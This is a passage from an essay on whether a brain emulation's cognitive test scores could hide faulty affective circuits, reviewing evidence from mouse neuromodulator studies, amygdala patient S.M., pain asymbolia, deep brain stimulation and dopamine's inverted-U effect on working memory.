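Nair and colleagues describe this pattern as an approximate line attractor. Imagine the whole group's activity as a ball in a long trough with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. If the ball is pushed up a side, it rolls back down, but if it is pushed along the floor, it stays about where it was left. Its position along the floor can therefore store a quantity, in this case how aggressive the mouse is. The attractor is only approximate because the floor slopes a little, so the ball slowly drifts back to the start.

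Cells that excite one another could in principle produce such a trough through ordinary synapses. The simplest model shows why that is hard. Let x be the activity of the group, w the strength with which the activity feeds back on itself, and τ_s the time for which a signal from one cell keeps acting on the next. Then

τ_s dx/dt = −x + w·x + input,

and once the input stops, x decays with a time constant of

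τ_n = τ_s / (1 − w).

If the state has to last about 100 seconds and the cells signal through fast synapses, with a τ_s of perhaps 0.1 seconds, w must be 0.999. If w is 1 per cent too low, the state lasts only 9 seconds. If it is 1 per cent too high, the activity grows until something else stops it. If the cells instead signal with a slow chemical whose τ_s is 20 seconds, w need only be 0.8, and with an error of 1 per cent either way the state still lasts between 96 and 104 seconds.

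A modeller working from a connectome would estimate w from the synapses and would probably assume that the signals are fast. If w were 0.8 and the signals actually lasted 20 seconds, the modeller could get w exactly right and the emulated mouse's aggression would still fade in half a second.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested whether the hypothalamus sustains the state itself or relays it from elsewhere. The mice couldn't fight because their heads had to be held still under a microscope, but watching other mice fight produces much the same pattern of activity. In eight mice, the researchers used a laser to activate five of the contributing cells at a time. Each two-second pulse raised activity in the pattern, and the increase lasted through the 20 seconds before the next pulse. Activity stopped rising after about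 three pulses. In seven mice, they activated five cells from a faster pattern, and its activity rose and fell back each time.

When Vinograd and colleagues activated single cells, one cell clearly influenced the other in about 36 per cent of the tested pairs of contributing cells. They then built computer models with the same density of connections. Models with only fast excitatory synapses could not hold the state for as long as real mice do, but models with signals that lasted about 20 seconds, plus some fast inhibition, could. The researchers don't rule out some contribution from fast synapses.

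The laser pulses moved the state up and down without causing any obvious change in the mice's behaviour. The state might still be visible in a free mouse, because a mouse with its head clamped has few ways to act aggressively.

Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues provide direct evidence that chemical signals hold the state in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*. They used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in these hypothalamic cells alone. The mice attacked less, the persistent activity shrank and the line attractor disappeared. But the cells' overall activity and their selectivity for the other mouse's sex and for particular behaviours fell only slightly.

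Comparing an emulation's firing with a real brain's could miss the absence of these receptors, because average activity and selectivity would both look nearly right without them. A test with an intruder would reveal the error, since the mice fought less, but a maze test probably would not.

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar trough in the same part of the hypothalamus in female mice. Its activity scales with how receptive the female is to mating, and it appears and disappears over days with her hormonal cycle. The gradual rise during mating showed only in a particular combination of the cells' signals that the analysis picked out, not in their sum. A scan would capture such a circuit on one day of the cycle, and the model would need the right hormones and receptors to reproduce how it changes from day to day.

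How much this concerns affect is debatable. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such states may contribute to emotional feelings in people. The recordings track the state's intensity and duration, but they don't establish whether being aggressive is pleasant or unpleasant for the mouse.

### Mice without serotonin or noradrenaline

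The enzyme tryptophan hydroxylase carries out the first step in making serotonin. Mice have two genes for it, one that works mainly in the body and one that works in the brain. *Genetic Disruption of Both Tryptophan Hydroxylase Genes Dramatically Reduces Serotonin* reports that mice lacking both genes are viable and show only subtle changes in behaviour, although males are smaller. Researchers had expected the loss of even the body gene alone to be fatal. They concluded that serotonin modulates behaviour but isn't essential to it.

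The subtle changes differ between studies. In *Abnormal anxiety- and depression-like behaviors in mice*, mice whose serotonin neurons couldn't make serotonin walked as far as normal mice but spent more time in bright and open places, which suggests less anxiety. They gave up struggling no sooner than other mice when forced to swim or hung by the tail, the usual tests for depression-like behaviour. Other researchers switched off the gene needed to make serotonin only once the mice were adults. Their paper, *Serotonin deficiency induced after brain maturation rescues consequences of early life adversity*, reports no change in anxiety in tests on about 40 animals, though one of the two altered groups ran around more.

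*Serotonin Deficiency Increases Context-Dependent Fear Learning Through Modulation of Hippocampal Activity* reports that mice without brain serotonin learned faster to fear a place where they had received shocks, moved more in response to the shocks, and later showed a stronger memory of the place. Mice lacking brain serotonin can therefore seem calmer on a maze but more fearful in a shock chamber. Gutknecht, Popp and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction of brain 5-HT synthesis deficiency, chronic stress and sex*, found that the emotional effects also differ with sex and chronic stress, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

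The fear result is mixed evidence on whether cognitive tests can reveal errors in affective circuits. The mice's scores changed when they had to learn which place was dangerous, so a memory test did detect the loss of serotonin. But the test used shocks, so it did not measure memory alone. Group living exposes more effects of the loss. *Serotonin drives aggression and social behaviors of laboratory male mice* reports on males living in a large shared enclosure. Those without brain serotonin kept normal daily rhythms and used the different parts of the enclosure much as other mice did. But their social behaviour was abnormal and their groups formed differently, which the researchers took as a sign of wider cognitive impairment.

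Animals that lack serotonin from conception can adapt to its absence as they develop. In *Tryptophan Hydroxylase 2 Knockout Male Rats Exhibit a Strengthened Oxytocin System*, rats without brain serotonin were less anxious and more aggressive, and their oxytocin system had changed. The same paper cites an experiment in which a toxin removed 82 per cent of the serotonin from one part of rats' prefrontal cortex and made them more anxious. An emulation of an adult brain that left out serotonin would be more like the toxin-treated rats, because its other circuits would have developed with serotonin and would then have to run without it. That might make the fault easier to notice, but the mice that lost serotonin as adults show that it doesn't always.

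A study of noradrenaline gives a cleaner example of a memory test that misses a change in affect. The mice in *Behavioral and Transcriptomic Changes Following Brain-Specific Loss of Noradrenergic Transmission* could not load noradrenaline into the vesicles that release it. They were less anxious than normal mice and froze more when returned to a place where they had received shocks. Yet they pulled their tails out of hot water as quickly as normal mice. In a comparison of about 20 animals, they also learned and later remembered the location of a platform hidden in a pool as well as normal mice did.

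### Wanting and liking

The loss of dopamine is harder to miss, because mice that can't make it barely move or eat. They starve within weeks of birth unless given L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine. Yet when these mice do drink, they still choose sweetened water over plain water.

This surprises people who think of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, as most researchers did in the 1980s. Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed this too, until experiments on animals' immediate reactions to tastes, such as licking their lips at something sweet, changed their minds. They came to think that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull towards a reward, rather than "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Consistent with this, the review *Putting desire on a budget* reports that changing an animal's dopamine doesn't alter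 which food it prefers when both are free, but more dopamine makes it work harder for the one it prefers.

An emulation with no dopamine would fail its movement tests immediately, so good task performance does rule out a gross error in the dopamine system. But good performance would mostly be evidence about wanting. If wanting and liking depend on different signals, an emulation could pursue its favourite food with normal vigour but enjoy it too little or too much.

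An animal's preference for the sweet bottle doesn't prove that it enjoys the taste either. Even rats without a working forebrain lick their lips at sugar.

### What "unchanged" means in a small study

Many of these findings depend on a test that showed no difference, and small studies often miss real differences. By the formula used earlier for the number of trials needed to detect tripled pain, with each mouse counted as one trial, a study with 14 mice in each of two separate groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.06 standard deviations. With seven mice in each group, the difference has to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the same chance. Statisticians would call both differences large. Corder and colleagues could detect smaller differences on some measures because they tested the same mice before and after the drug. Still, a mouse study that reports "no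 change in anxiety" has usually ruled out only a large change.

The tests are also narrow. They show that a mouse can find a hidden platform and prefers sugar, but no mouse has taken anything like the planning and language tests that a human emulation would face. If those tests are more sensitive to changes in affect than a water maze is, the animal results overstate how easily such changes could go unnoticed.

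Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to feeling. A mouse that stops running from a painful floor may no longer mind the pain, or it may mind just as much but have lost the drive to act on it. Corder and colleagues' tests can't fully separate these possibilities. In the rat study of missing serotonin, the animals spent more time on the open arms of the maze, but the researchers point out that the rats might have been less aware of the difference between open and closed arms. What looks like a change in mood with perception intact could therefore be a change in perception.

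### Better learning and more lasting pain

Some alterations change cognition and affect together. In 1999 researchers created mice with extra NR2B, a component of NMDA receptors, in the forebrain. Receptors with more NR2B stay open longer, which makes it easier for a synapse to strengthen when the neurons it connects fire at nearly the same time. These "Doogie" mice did better than normal mice on several tests of learning and memory.

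Two years later another group reported that the same mice reacted more strongly and for longer when an injection inflamed a paw, although their responses to brief pain were normal. The laboratory that had made the mice questioned whether they felt more pain or had just learned better from it. The two explanations may overlap, since lasting pain depends partly on the same strengthening of synapses as memory.

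The argument for transfer relies on this kind of link. One change to one receptor affected both learning and pain, so a tester who noticed either effect would have had reason to check for the other. Linssen and Koene's standard of matching scores would count the improved learning as a mismatch, but a developer whose emulation remembers slightly too well may not see a problem to investigate. The tester would also have to wait for inflammation, because the extra pain appeared only then and a pinprick test would have missed it.

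Mice with a less active form of the enzyme PDE4B also learn better than normal, but they seem less anxious. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint about the ethics of brain emulation that has not been peer reviewed, compares these mice with the Doogie mice and a third line that carries a gene found only in humans. It argues that how much a brain suffers depends on how it became more intelligent, rather than on the intelligence itself. Three lines of mice are weak evidence for such a general claim. If it is even roughly true, a high score on a learning test could come with more pain or with less anxiety, and a tester would have to know what had changed inside the emulation to tell which.

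## People whose affect changes while perception and cognition do not

Patients and volunteers whose affect has changed are our closest comparison to an emulation with inaccurate affective circuits, because they can take cognitive tests and report how they feel. There are few of them, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others. The best-tested is a woman known as S.M.

### Life without an amygdala

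S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) reported in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* that her scores on standard tests of IQ, memory, language and perception were in the normal range and had been stable for two decades. They tried to frighten her to find out whether she could still feel fear.

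S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. The researchers first took her to an exotic pet shop, where she went straight to the snakes, held one for more than three minutes, and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger ones, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She later led a group of strangers through a haunted house, where she laughed at the actors who jumped out and frightened one of them by poking the actor's head. Her fear ratings stayed at 0 throughout. Ten scary film clips produced little or no fear, but clips meant to provoke disgust, anger, sadness or happiness did provoke those emotions.

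For three months, a handheld computer also prompted her three times a day to report how she felt. She responded 156 times, rating 50 emotion words. The only words she consistently gave the lowest possible rating were afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed.

S.M.'s remarks about snakes suggest that self-report can mislead, because she seems to have kept the opinion that snakes are hateful without the reaction that usually goes with it. But self-report didn't fail completely, since she scored close to the minimum on eight questionnaires about fear.

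She would probably pass most of the tests that Linssen and Koene outline for emulations. Targeted tests could still reveal her impairment, because she is very poor at recognising fear in faces and at learning that a signal predicts something unpleasant. In everyday life, she also has trouble noticing and avoiding danger, and robbers have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

### A breath of carbon dioxide

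Feinstein and colleagues thought the amygdala links sights and sounds to the brainstem and hypothalamic circuits that produce a state of fear. Those circuits were intact in S.M., so the researchers predicted that signals from inside the body, such as the pain of a heart attack, might still frighten her by reaching the brainstem directly.

*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) tested this with air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. A single deep breath makes people feel that they are suffocating, and some panic for up to a minute. S.M. took part, as did the identical twins A.M. and B.G., who also have damage to both amygdalas. The senior researcher, John Wemmie, had found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly, and he expected the same in people. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of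 brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) quotes him as "completely surprised" by the result.

All three patients panicked. Jarrett (2013), in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala*, describes S.M. groping for the mask within seconds, crying for help, and then going rigid. S.M. called it the worst feeling she had ever had. The patients panicked again when the team repeated the test, but plain air had no effect on them. Only three of 12 people with intact amygdalas panicked, and unlike the patients, those three had been nervous while the team prepared the equipment.

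The researchers suggest that the amygdala normally restrains panic, so that losing it makes panic more likely. The data support this only weakly. Six of the 15 people panicked, including all three patients. If panic had nothing to do with the amygdala, the chance that those six would include all three patients is about 4 per cent, and the twins may share a tendency to panic for some other reason. But one patient is enough to show that panic is possible without an amygdala. An infusion of isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline, later made both twins anxious and gave one of them a panic attack.

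The toy model of pain and performance needs only one more term to describe S.M. Let s_out be threats from outside the body and s_in threats from inside it, and let

a = k_out·s_out + k_in·s_in.

The snakes, the haunted house and the films all raised s_out but left s_in at zero, so they showed that k_out was close to zero in S.M. but could not measure k_in, which turned out to be at least normal.

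An emulation could likewise have an untested route to distress. Suppose a developer switches off an emulation's amygdala to protect its welfare, then tests the emulation with frightening pictures and stories. It seems fearless, but its brainstem still responds to the carbon dioxide level in its simulated blood, which is only a number in the body model. If a bug let that number drift upwards, the emulation could panic until somebody corrected it, whereas S.M. could stop her own panic by pulling off the mask.

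Jarrett asks how people who never feel fear could know that this was fear. S.M. talks about fear appropriately. According to the University of Iowa, she felt terror before the disease took hold in adolescence, so she may remember it. The patients' physical signs, such as a racing heart, also matched those of the three controls who panicked.

Not everyone with S.M.'s condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, is affected as she is. NEJM Clinician describes five women with the disease whose damage is confined to the basolateral part of the amygdala, and reports that anxiety and panic disorders are common among people who have it. If partial damage can raise anxiety while complete damage removes most fear, an emulation with a roughly modelled amygdala might be worse off than one with no amygdala.

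### Pain that doesn't seem to matter

People with pain asymbolia notice a pinprick but don't seem to mind it. Some smile or offer the other hand. The condition follows brain damage, often a stroke near the insula, a part of the cortex folded deep in the side of the brain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (2021) put the number of reported cases at about 30.

Berthier and colleagues carried out the most careful study in 1988. According to Griffith and Kind's *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023), the researchers accepted only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. Six people qualified. They barely flinched when the researchers applied heat, hard pressure and pinpricks or threatened them with slaps.

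For three of the six patients, the researchers also measured how strong an electric current had to be before it hurt and before it became unbearable. The current began to hurt at an average of 5.1 milliamps in these patients and 3.9 in five healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the current that hurt and the current that was unbearable was over 600 per cent larger in the patients. However, by the formula used for the mouse studies, a comparison of three patients with five controls has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two standard deviations. The patients' perception of pain could therefore have been noticeably dulled without the test detecting it.

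The philosopher Nikola Grahek made asymbolia famous as pain without painfulness. In his view, pain has a sensory part and an affective part, and asymbolia removes the affective part. Colin Klein (2015), in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, point out that asymbolics have also ignored threats that were not yet painful, such as loud noises and oncoming trucks. *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) adds that Berthier's six patients did not react to threatening gestures, and that five of them also ignored verbal threats.

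If Grahek is right, an emulation that laughed at pinpricks would have a fault in the circuits that make pain unpleasant. If Klein is right, its pain could be copied accurately, and the fault would lie in its concern for its body. Unlike a stroke patient, an uploaded person might also stop caring about cuts and burns because her body is now software that engineers can restore. Her testers would struggle to tell that change of mind from a modelling error.

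Griffith and Kind doubt that the cases show pain at all. Most asymbolics also have aphasia, a loss of language, or can't understand spoken words, so their answers are hard to interpret. When an examiner asked one of the first patients whether a prick hurt, she replied, "it hurts, but I don't know what that really is", and wondered whether the pain was in her heart. In a later group of ten patients, five recovered from asymbolia as their aphasia cleared. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is a symptom of several conditions rather than a disorder in its own right.

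A single clear case without language problems would answer much of this objection. A 1948 report by Rubins and Friedman is one of the few candidates, but two of their patients insisted that the pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. A more basic problem is that, according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, no later study has replicated asymbolia after insula damage, some patients with such damage became more sensitive to pain, and the strokes of Berthier's patients often reached neighbouring areas.

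Asymbolia is therefore weaker evidence of a change in affect alone than S.M.'s case is. Even on Grahek's reading, most of the patients would fail tests of language, so cognitive tests would not miss the condition entirely. Berthier's patients also seemed unable to learn how to protect themselves.

### An electrode two millimetres too low

Doctors treat some people with Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, usually into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Each electrode has several contacts along its tip, and doctors try them one at a time to find which works best. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman who had never been depressed, and whose doctors were testing the lowest contact on her left side.

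Within five seconds of the doctors turning on the current, the woman's face showed deep sadness. She cried, said she no longer wished to live and described herself as worthless, but she stayed alert and told the doctors she wasn't in pain. They switched off the current after seven minutes, and the depression lifted in less than 90 seconds. For the next five minutes she was unusually cheerful and playfully pulled the examiner's tie. She remembered the whole episode.

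The contact lay in the middle of the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons, 2 millimetres below the contacts that relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. The pulses probably affected only a few cubic millimetres of tissue. The team repeated the stimulation on two later days without telling her when the current was on. The stimulation depressed her both times, and pretending to switch it on had no effect.

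Her mood and her movement each changed without the other. When the team turned off the stimulation that treated her Parkinson's disease, her score for movement problems rose from 10 to 35 out of 108, but her mood stayed the same. When they turned on the lowest contact, she became severely depressed, but her Parkinson's symptoms stayed the same. A lack of dopamine is therefore an unlikely cause of the depression, because she was not depressed even when her Parkinson's symptoms were at their worst. Bejjani and colleagues suspected inhibitory neurons that run from the substantia nigra to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

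An emulation whose substantia nigra fired wrongly in one tiny area might therefore despair and still pass its movement tests. The evidence about cognition is weaker. Bejjani and colleagues report no change in the cognitive symptoms of her Parkinson's disease, but they relied on clinical observation rather than memory and attention tests. They also list poorer concentration among her depressive symptoms, so a demanding attention test might have detected a change.

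Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues (2009), in *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation*, describe a similar patient, a man of 58 who felt severe fear, with sweating and a fast heartbeat, while surgeons were testing an electrode. He later became severely depressed although his movement was excellent, and the depression vanished abruptly when doctors switched to another contact. Simmons and Dashtipour (2015) report a third case in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, in which a man became depressed within 90 seconds. His score on a depression questionnaire was 15 before, 19 during and 6 afterwards. The score changed more when the depression lifted than when it began, which is a reason to use more than one scale when testing an emulation. Stimulation can also lift mood, as it did in the 22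 patients of *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*.

Bejjani's hospital also provides a count of the contacts that did not cause sudden depression, which is rare in this literature. The team had treated 20 patients, each with two electrodes of four contacts, and only one of the roughly 160 contacts caused it. Most small disturbances in this part of the brain evidently do not change mood, at least during the few minutes that doctors spend on each contact.

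Simmons and Dashtipour note that depression after deep brain stimulation surgery usually develops gradually. *Mixed Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on Depressive Symptomatology in Parkinson’s Disease* cites an analysis of 82 studies in which 8 per cent of 1,398 patients had depression after treatment. The electrodes did not cause all of this depression. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) lists other possible causes, including a patient's predisposition and a sudden cut in dopamine medication.

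Longer-term effects give some support to transfer. *Mixed Effects* reports that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can affect attention, memory and planning as well as emotion, so a disturbance that changes mood may well change cognitive scores too over months.

### The same hormones, different moods

Hormones can change mood without brain injury. In a 1998 trial, researchers suppressed the ovarian hormones of women with and without premenstrual syndrome and then added the hormones back. The same hormones altered mood only in the women with the syndrome.

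*Subgenual cingulate resting regional cerebral blood flow in premenstrual dysphoric disorder* (2021) sets out how a later study of this kind worked.

1. Every woman received a monthly injection of leuprolide, a drug that stops the ovaries from releasing oestradiol (the main oestrogen) and progesterone.
2. After three months, the researchers checked the women with premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of the syndrome that centres on mood. Only those whose symptoms had gone continued.
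3. The injections went on for another three months, and the researchers added back the hormones in a double-blind crossover, so neither the women nor the staff treating them knew who was getting which treatment.

Because the ovaries stayed inactive, the researchers rather than the menstrual cycle controlled the hormone levels. The second step also limits the result to women whose symptoms depend on ovarian hormones, and some women's do not. *Premenstrual Exacerbations of Mood Disorders* describes a trial in which 33 women received leuprolide or a placebo. The drug helped those with premenstrual syndrome but not those with an existing depression that worsened before their periods.

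*The steroid metabolome in women with premenstrual dysphoric disorder* (2017) found no difference between women with and without the disorder in blood levels of oestradiol or progesterone, or in the absolute levels of the substances that the body makes from them. The difference presumably lies in how the brain responds to these hormones. Allopregnanolone, a product of progesterone that acts on GABA receptors, may be involved. *Premenstrual Exacerbations of Mood Disorders* reports that sepranolone, a drug that opposes allopregnanolone, reduced symptoms in women with the disorder, although the effect on the core mood symptoms was marginal.

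In the modulator equation given earlier for the fly model, the women would differ mainly in a_i, a neuron's response, rather than in m_i, the concentration around it. An emulation with the right hormone levels could therefore still have the wrong monthly pattern of moods, and its testers might not notice if they observed the emulation during only one week of the simulated cycle.

These studies measured symptoms. The 2021 study, for example, used a rating scale for premenstrual tension to decide whose symptoms had gone. A gross loss of memory would have been obvious, but mood ratings can't show whether attention or memory shifted slightly at the same time. The hormone studies are therefore good evidence that hormone levels alone don't determine affect, but much weaker evidence that mood changes while cognition stays exactly the same.

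### Suggestion and opioids

Hypnotic suggestions can also change how unpleasant a pain is. In a 1997 experiment described in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* (2024), Rainville and colleagues scanned the brains of eight people who respond strongly to hypnosis while applying painful heat. Under hypnosis, they suggested that the heat would feel more or less unpleasant. Ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, but ratings of the heat's intensity did not. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose and fell with unpleasantness. Hypnosis without a suggestion had little effect on the brain's response to the heat.

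The eight volunteers had intact brains, so the change did not come from damage like S.M.'s. In the toy model, the suggestion changed k but not s. Measuring an emulation's k when it is calm would show its value only in that state. To match the original brain, the emulation's k would also have to rise and fall with expectation, context and other people's words.

Researchers chose the experiment's eight subjects for their suggestibility, a group that does not represent the public. The subjects knew which ratings the hypnotist was hoping for, and their ratings were the main evidence of how they felt. No one tested their memory or reasoning, and "perception" here means a judgement of how hot something felt. A later imaging study, *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* (2021), used electric shocks and suggestions of both more and less pain. Its design could not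 separate the effect of hypnosis from that of the suggestions.

Patients on morphine also sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Klein and Duval call this a tricky case because people on powerful opiates rarely introspect accurately. *Modulation of the Negative Affective Dimension of Pain* (2019) says that morphine has long been known to affect the emotional side of pain more than the sensory side, and supports this with experiments on rats. A low dose did not change the pressure at which rats with nerve injuries withdrew a paw, but it reduced their efforts to escape from a place where they felt pain. Injecting morphine into the anterior cingulate cortex had the same results.

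Newer evidence makes opioids look less selective. *Central Nervous System Targets* (2020) explains that researchers can't measure a rodent's ongoing pain by poking it, so they check whether it comes to prefer a place where it once had relief. Results depend a good deal on the measure. In *Pharmacological sensitivity of reflexive and nonreflexive outcomes*, mice with acid in the belly writhed less after morphine, but no dose restored their normal interest in a reward. On that test, morphine seemed to relieve the sensory side of pain and not the affective side, the reverse of its reputation. Ibuprofen-type drugs restored the mice's interest. However, morphine might have reduced their interest in the reward directly, which would hide any relief.

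Drugs can also change how strongly people feel for others. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with psilocybin, LSD, MDMA and alcohol. In all but one, the drug changed people's emotional response to others but not how well they judged what others were feeling. Linssen and Koene's examples of social tests mostly measure that judgment, so they would probably miss a similar change in an emulation.

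### How much cognition anyone tested

Placing the cases side by side shows how unevenly researchers tested perception and cognition.

| Case | People | Perception and cognition | Change in affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.M. | 1 | Normal IQ, memory, language and perception; poor at reading and learning fear | Almost no fear of outside threats |
| Carbon dioxide | 3 patients, 12 controls | For S.M., the tests above | Panic in all 3 patients |
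| Pain asymbolia, 1988 | 6 | Screening for dementia and confusion; pain thresholds in 3 | Little or no distress at pain |
| Electrode, 1999 | 1 of 20 treated | Clinical observation only | Severe depression within seconds |
| Ovarian hormones | Women with and without the syndrome | Mood ratings, which do not measure cognition | Low mood in only one group |
| Hypnosis, 1997 | 8 | Ratings of heat intensity | Unpleasantness up or down |

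Only S.M. took tests at all like those an emulation would face. Much of the evidence from humans that affect can change in ways ordinary cognitive tests miss comes from her, and from Bejjani's patient if one trusts a neurologist's observations.

S.M.'s scores also met a less demanding standard than an emulation's would have to. Scores in the normal range show that she did about as well as other people, but nobody has her scores from before the disease. If her IQ would have been 110 without the disease and is now 98, it is still in the normal range. An emulation has to match one particular person, so a score 12 points below the original's would be a mismatch. Some emulations with faults like hers might therefore fail a comparison with the original's scores, a test that could not be done for S.M.

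The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because doctors write up patients whose problems are strikingly narrow. Patients whose strokes blunt their moods, slow their thinking and garble their speech are much more common but less likely to be reported. Like the mouse experiments, the published cases therefore show that such narrow faults are possible, but not how common they are.

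All of this evidence depends on what people say about their feelings, which sometimes doesn't match their behaviour, as when S.M. picked up a snake. With a human patient, researchers can at least check those reports against a racing heart or crying. An emulation's heartbeat would come from the same modelled brainstem whose accuracy is in question, so a calm pulse would be weak evidence that a report of feeling calm was accurate.

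## Tasks that depend on neuromodulators and emotion

S.M. kept normal test scores without an amygdala, but many other changes to the brain's chemistry and emotional circuits do lower scores. These effects are the best empirical case for inferring accurate affect from accurate cognition. If affect and cognition use the same cells and chemicals, an emulation that models them badly should make errors on sufficiently demanding tests.

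### Whether emotion and cognition share circuits

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, has argued since 2008 that brain regions shouldn't be divided into affective and cognitive ones. People usually treat the amygdala as an emotion region and the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, as a cognitive one. He thinks complex behaviour comes from coalitions of regions that change with the situation, and none of them belongs to emotion or cognition alone. Some regions, called hubs, have so many connections that they control much of the flow of information between the others. Pessoa (2015) uses rodent and human data to argue that the amygdala has wider functions than the usual account allows.

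According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, the basolateral amygdala exchanges signals with much of the cortex, including areas involved in deliberation. The prefrontal cortex can strengthen amygdala responses as well as weaken them. *Subgenual anterior cingulate cortex controls sadness-induced modulations* cites half a dozen studies in which low mood or anxiety impaired working memory, so an emulation that was constantly sadder than the original should do worse on an N-back test.

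Even if reasoning and emotion share the same hubs, they can depend on different settings within them, so an emulation could model the hubs accurately enough for reasoning but not for emotion. *Understanding Emotions* includes the amygdala in its network of hubs, but S.M. had a normal IQ without one. In the mouse hypothalamus, disrupting two peptide receptors abolished a lasting aggressive state, but the same cells kept most of their selectivity for particular behaviours.

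Glascher et al. (2012) describe evidence that the ventral part of the prefrontal cortex, on the underside, connects strongly to the limbic system and handles value and reward, while the dorsolateral part, higher on the outer side, connects to the parietal lobe and handles working memory and control. Most of the tests that Linssen and Koene list for emulations would rely more on the dorsolateral part. Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones (2015) agree with much of Pessoa's book but think some psychological phenomena fit "at least occasional independence" of emotion from cognition.

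Shackman (2015) also concludes from Pessoa's work that nobody can infer the brain's functional networks from anatomy alone. Regions with no direct connection often act together, and regulatory signals can travel by indirect paths. An error in an affective circuit could therefore disturb a distant cognitive one, but a tester can't determine how much from a wiring diagram. In the toy model of pain and performance, integration means that the coupling, e, is above zero, but its size for a given task has to come from experiments on that task.

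### Dopamine in movement

Errors in dopamine are the easiest to notice. Parkinson's disease kills cells in the substantia nigra that supply dopamine to part of the striatum, a structure deep in each hemisphere. This part helps to start movements and set their size, so losing this dopamine makes patients slow and stiff. A peg-board test would reveal a similar loss in an emulation.

But the substantia nigra is only one source of dopamine. Dopamine neurons in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area mostly supply the lower part of the striatum, which is important for motivation, and the prefrontal cortex, which working memory needs. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* cites an experiment in which researchers manipulated nigral dopamine neurons with light and found no specific effect on short-term memory. So peg-board and N-back scores test different dopamine pathways,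 and neither directly tests the one for motivation.

Some Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine at its receptors, move much better but start to gamble or shop compulsively. A test of movement would detect the improvement but not the compulsive behavior.

### Dopamine and the inverted U

The evidence for an effect on working memory is old and strong. *Compensatory neural mechanisms in cognitively unimpaired Parkinson disease* credits Brozoski and colleagues with showing in 1979 that monkeys do very badly on a delayed-response task, in which they must remember something for a short time before acting, once their prefrontal cortex has lost its dopamine. Blocking one family of dopamine receptors there, the D1 type, also impairs working memory. So does stimulating them too strongly, as *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* explains. Plotted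 against dopamine, performance therefore rises to a peak and falls again, a shape that researchers call an inverted U. The simplest formula for it is

P = P_max − c·(d − d*)²,

where P is performance, d is how strongly dopamine stimulates the receptors, d* is the best level, P_max is performance at that level, and c is how steeply performance falls on either side.

This supports transfer, because an N-back score can reveal too much dopamine as well as too little. But the score can miss errors in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that P_max and c are both 100 and d* is 1. A person whose d is 0.8 and an emulation whose d is 1.2 both score 96, so the score can't distinguish them, even though the emulation has 50% more dopamine stimulation. The score also changes little with small errors near the peak, where the curve is nearly flat. If the original's d is 1 and the emulation's is 0.9, the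 emulation scores one point lower. If the original's d is 0.6, the same drop of 0.1 lowers the score by nine points.

A drug can distinguish systems on opposite sides of the curve. Raising d by 0.2 in the first example would improve the person's score from 96 to 100 and lower the emulation's to 84. Something similar seems to happen in people. *Paradoxical dopaminergic drug effects in extraversion* describes a study in which strongly extraverted volunteers did the 2-back and 3-back tasks faster than less extraverted ones on a placebo. Sulpiride, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, sped up the less extraverted volunteers and slowed the strongly extraverted ones, reversing the order. The paper warns that researchers often use the inverted U to explain such results only after seeing them.

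The curve is also too simple, because the effect of dopamine depends on task difficulty and a person's baseline ability, and different tasks have different curves. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* (Floresco, 2013), a review that draws on work with rats, reports that set-shifting (switching to a new rule) needs both D1 and D2 receptors, but that stimulating them beyond normal levels doesn't appear to harm it. An emulation with far too much prefrontal dopamine might therefore still do well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which tests set-shifting.

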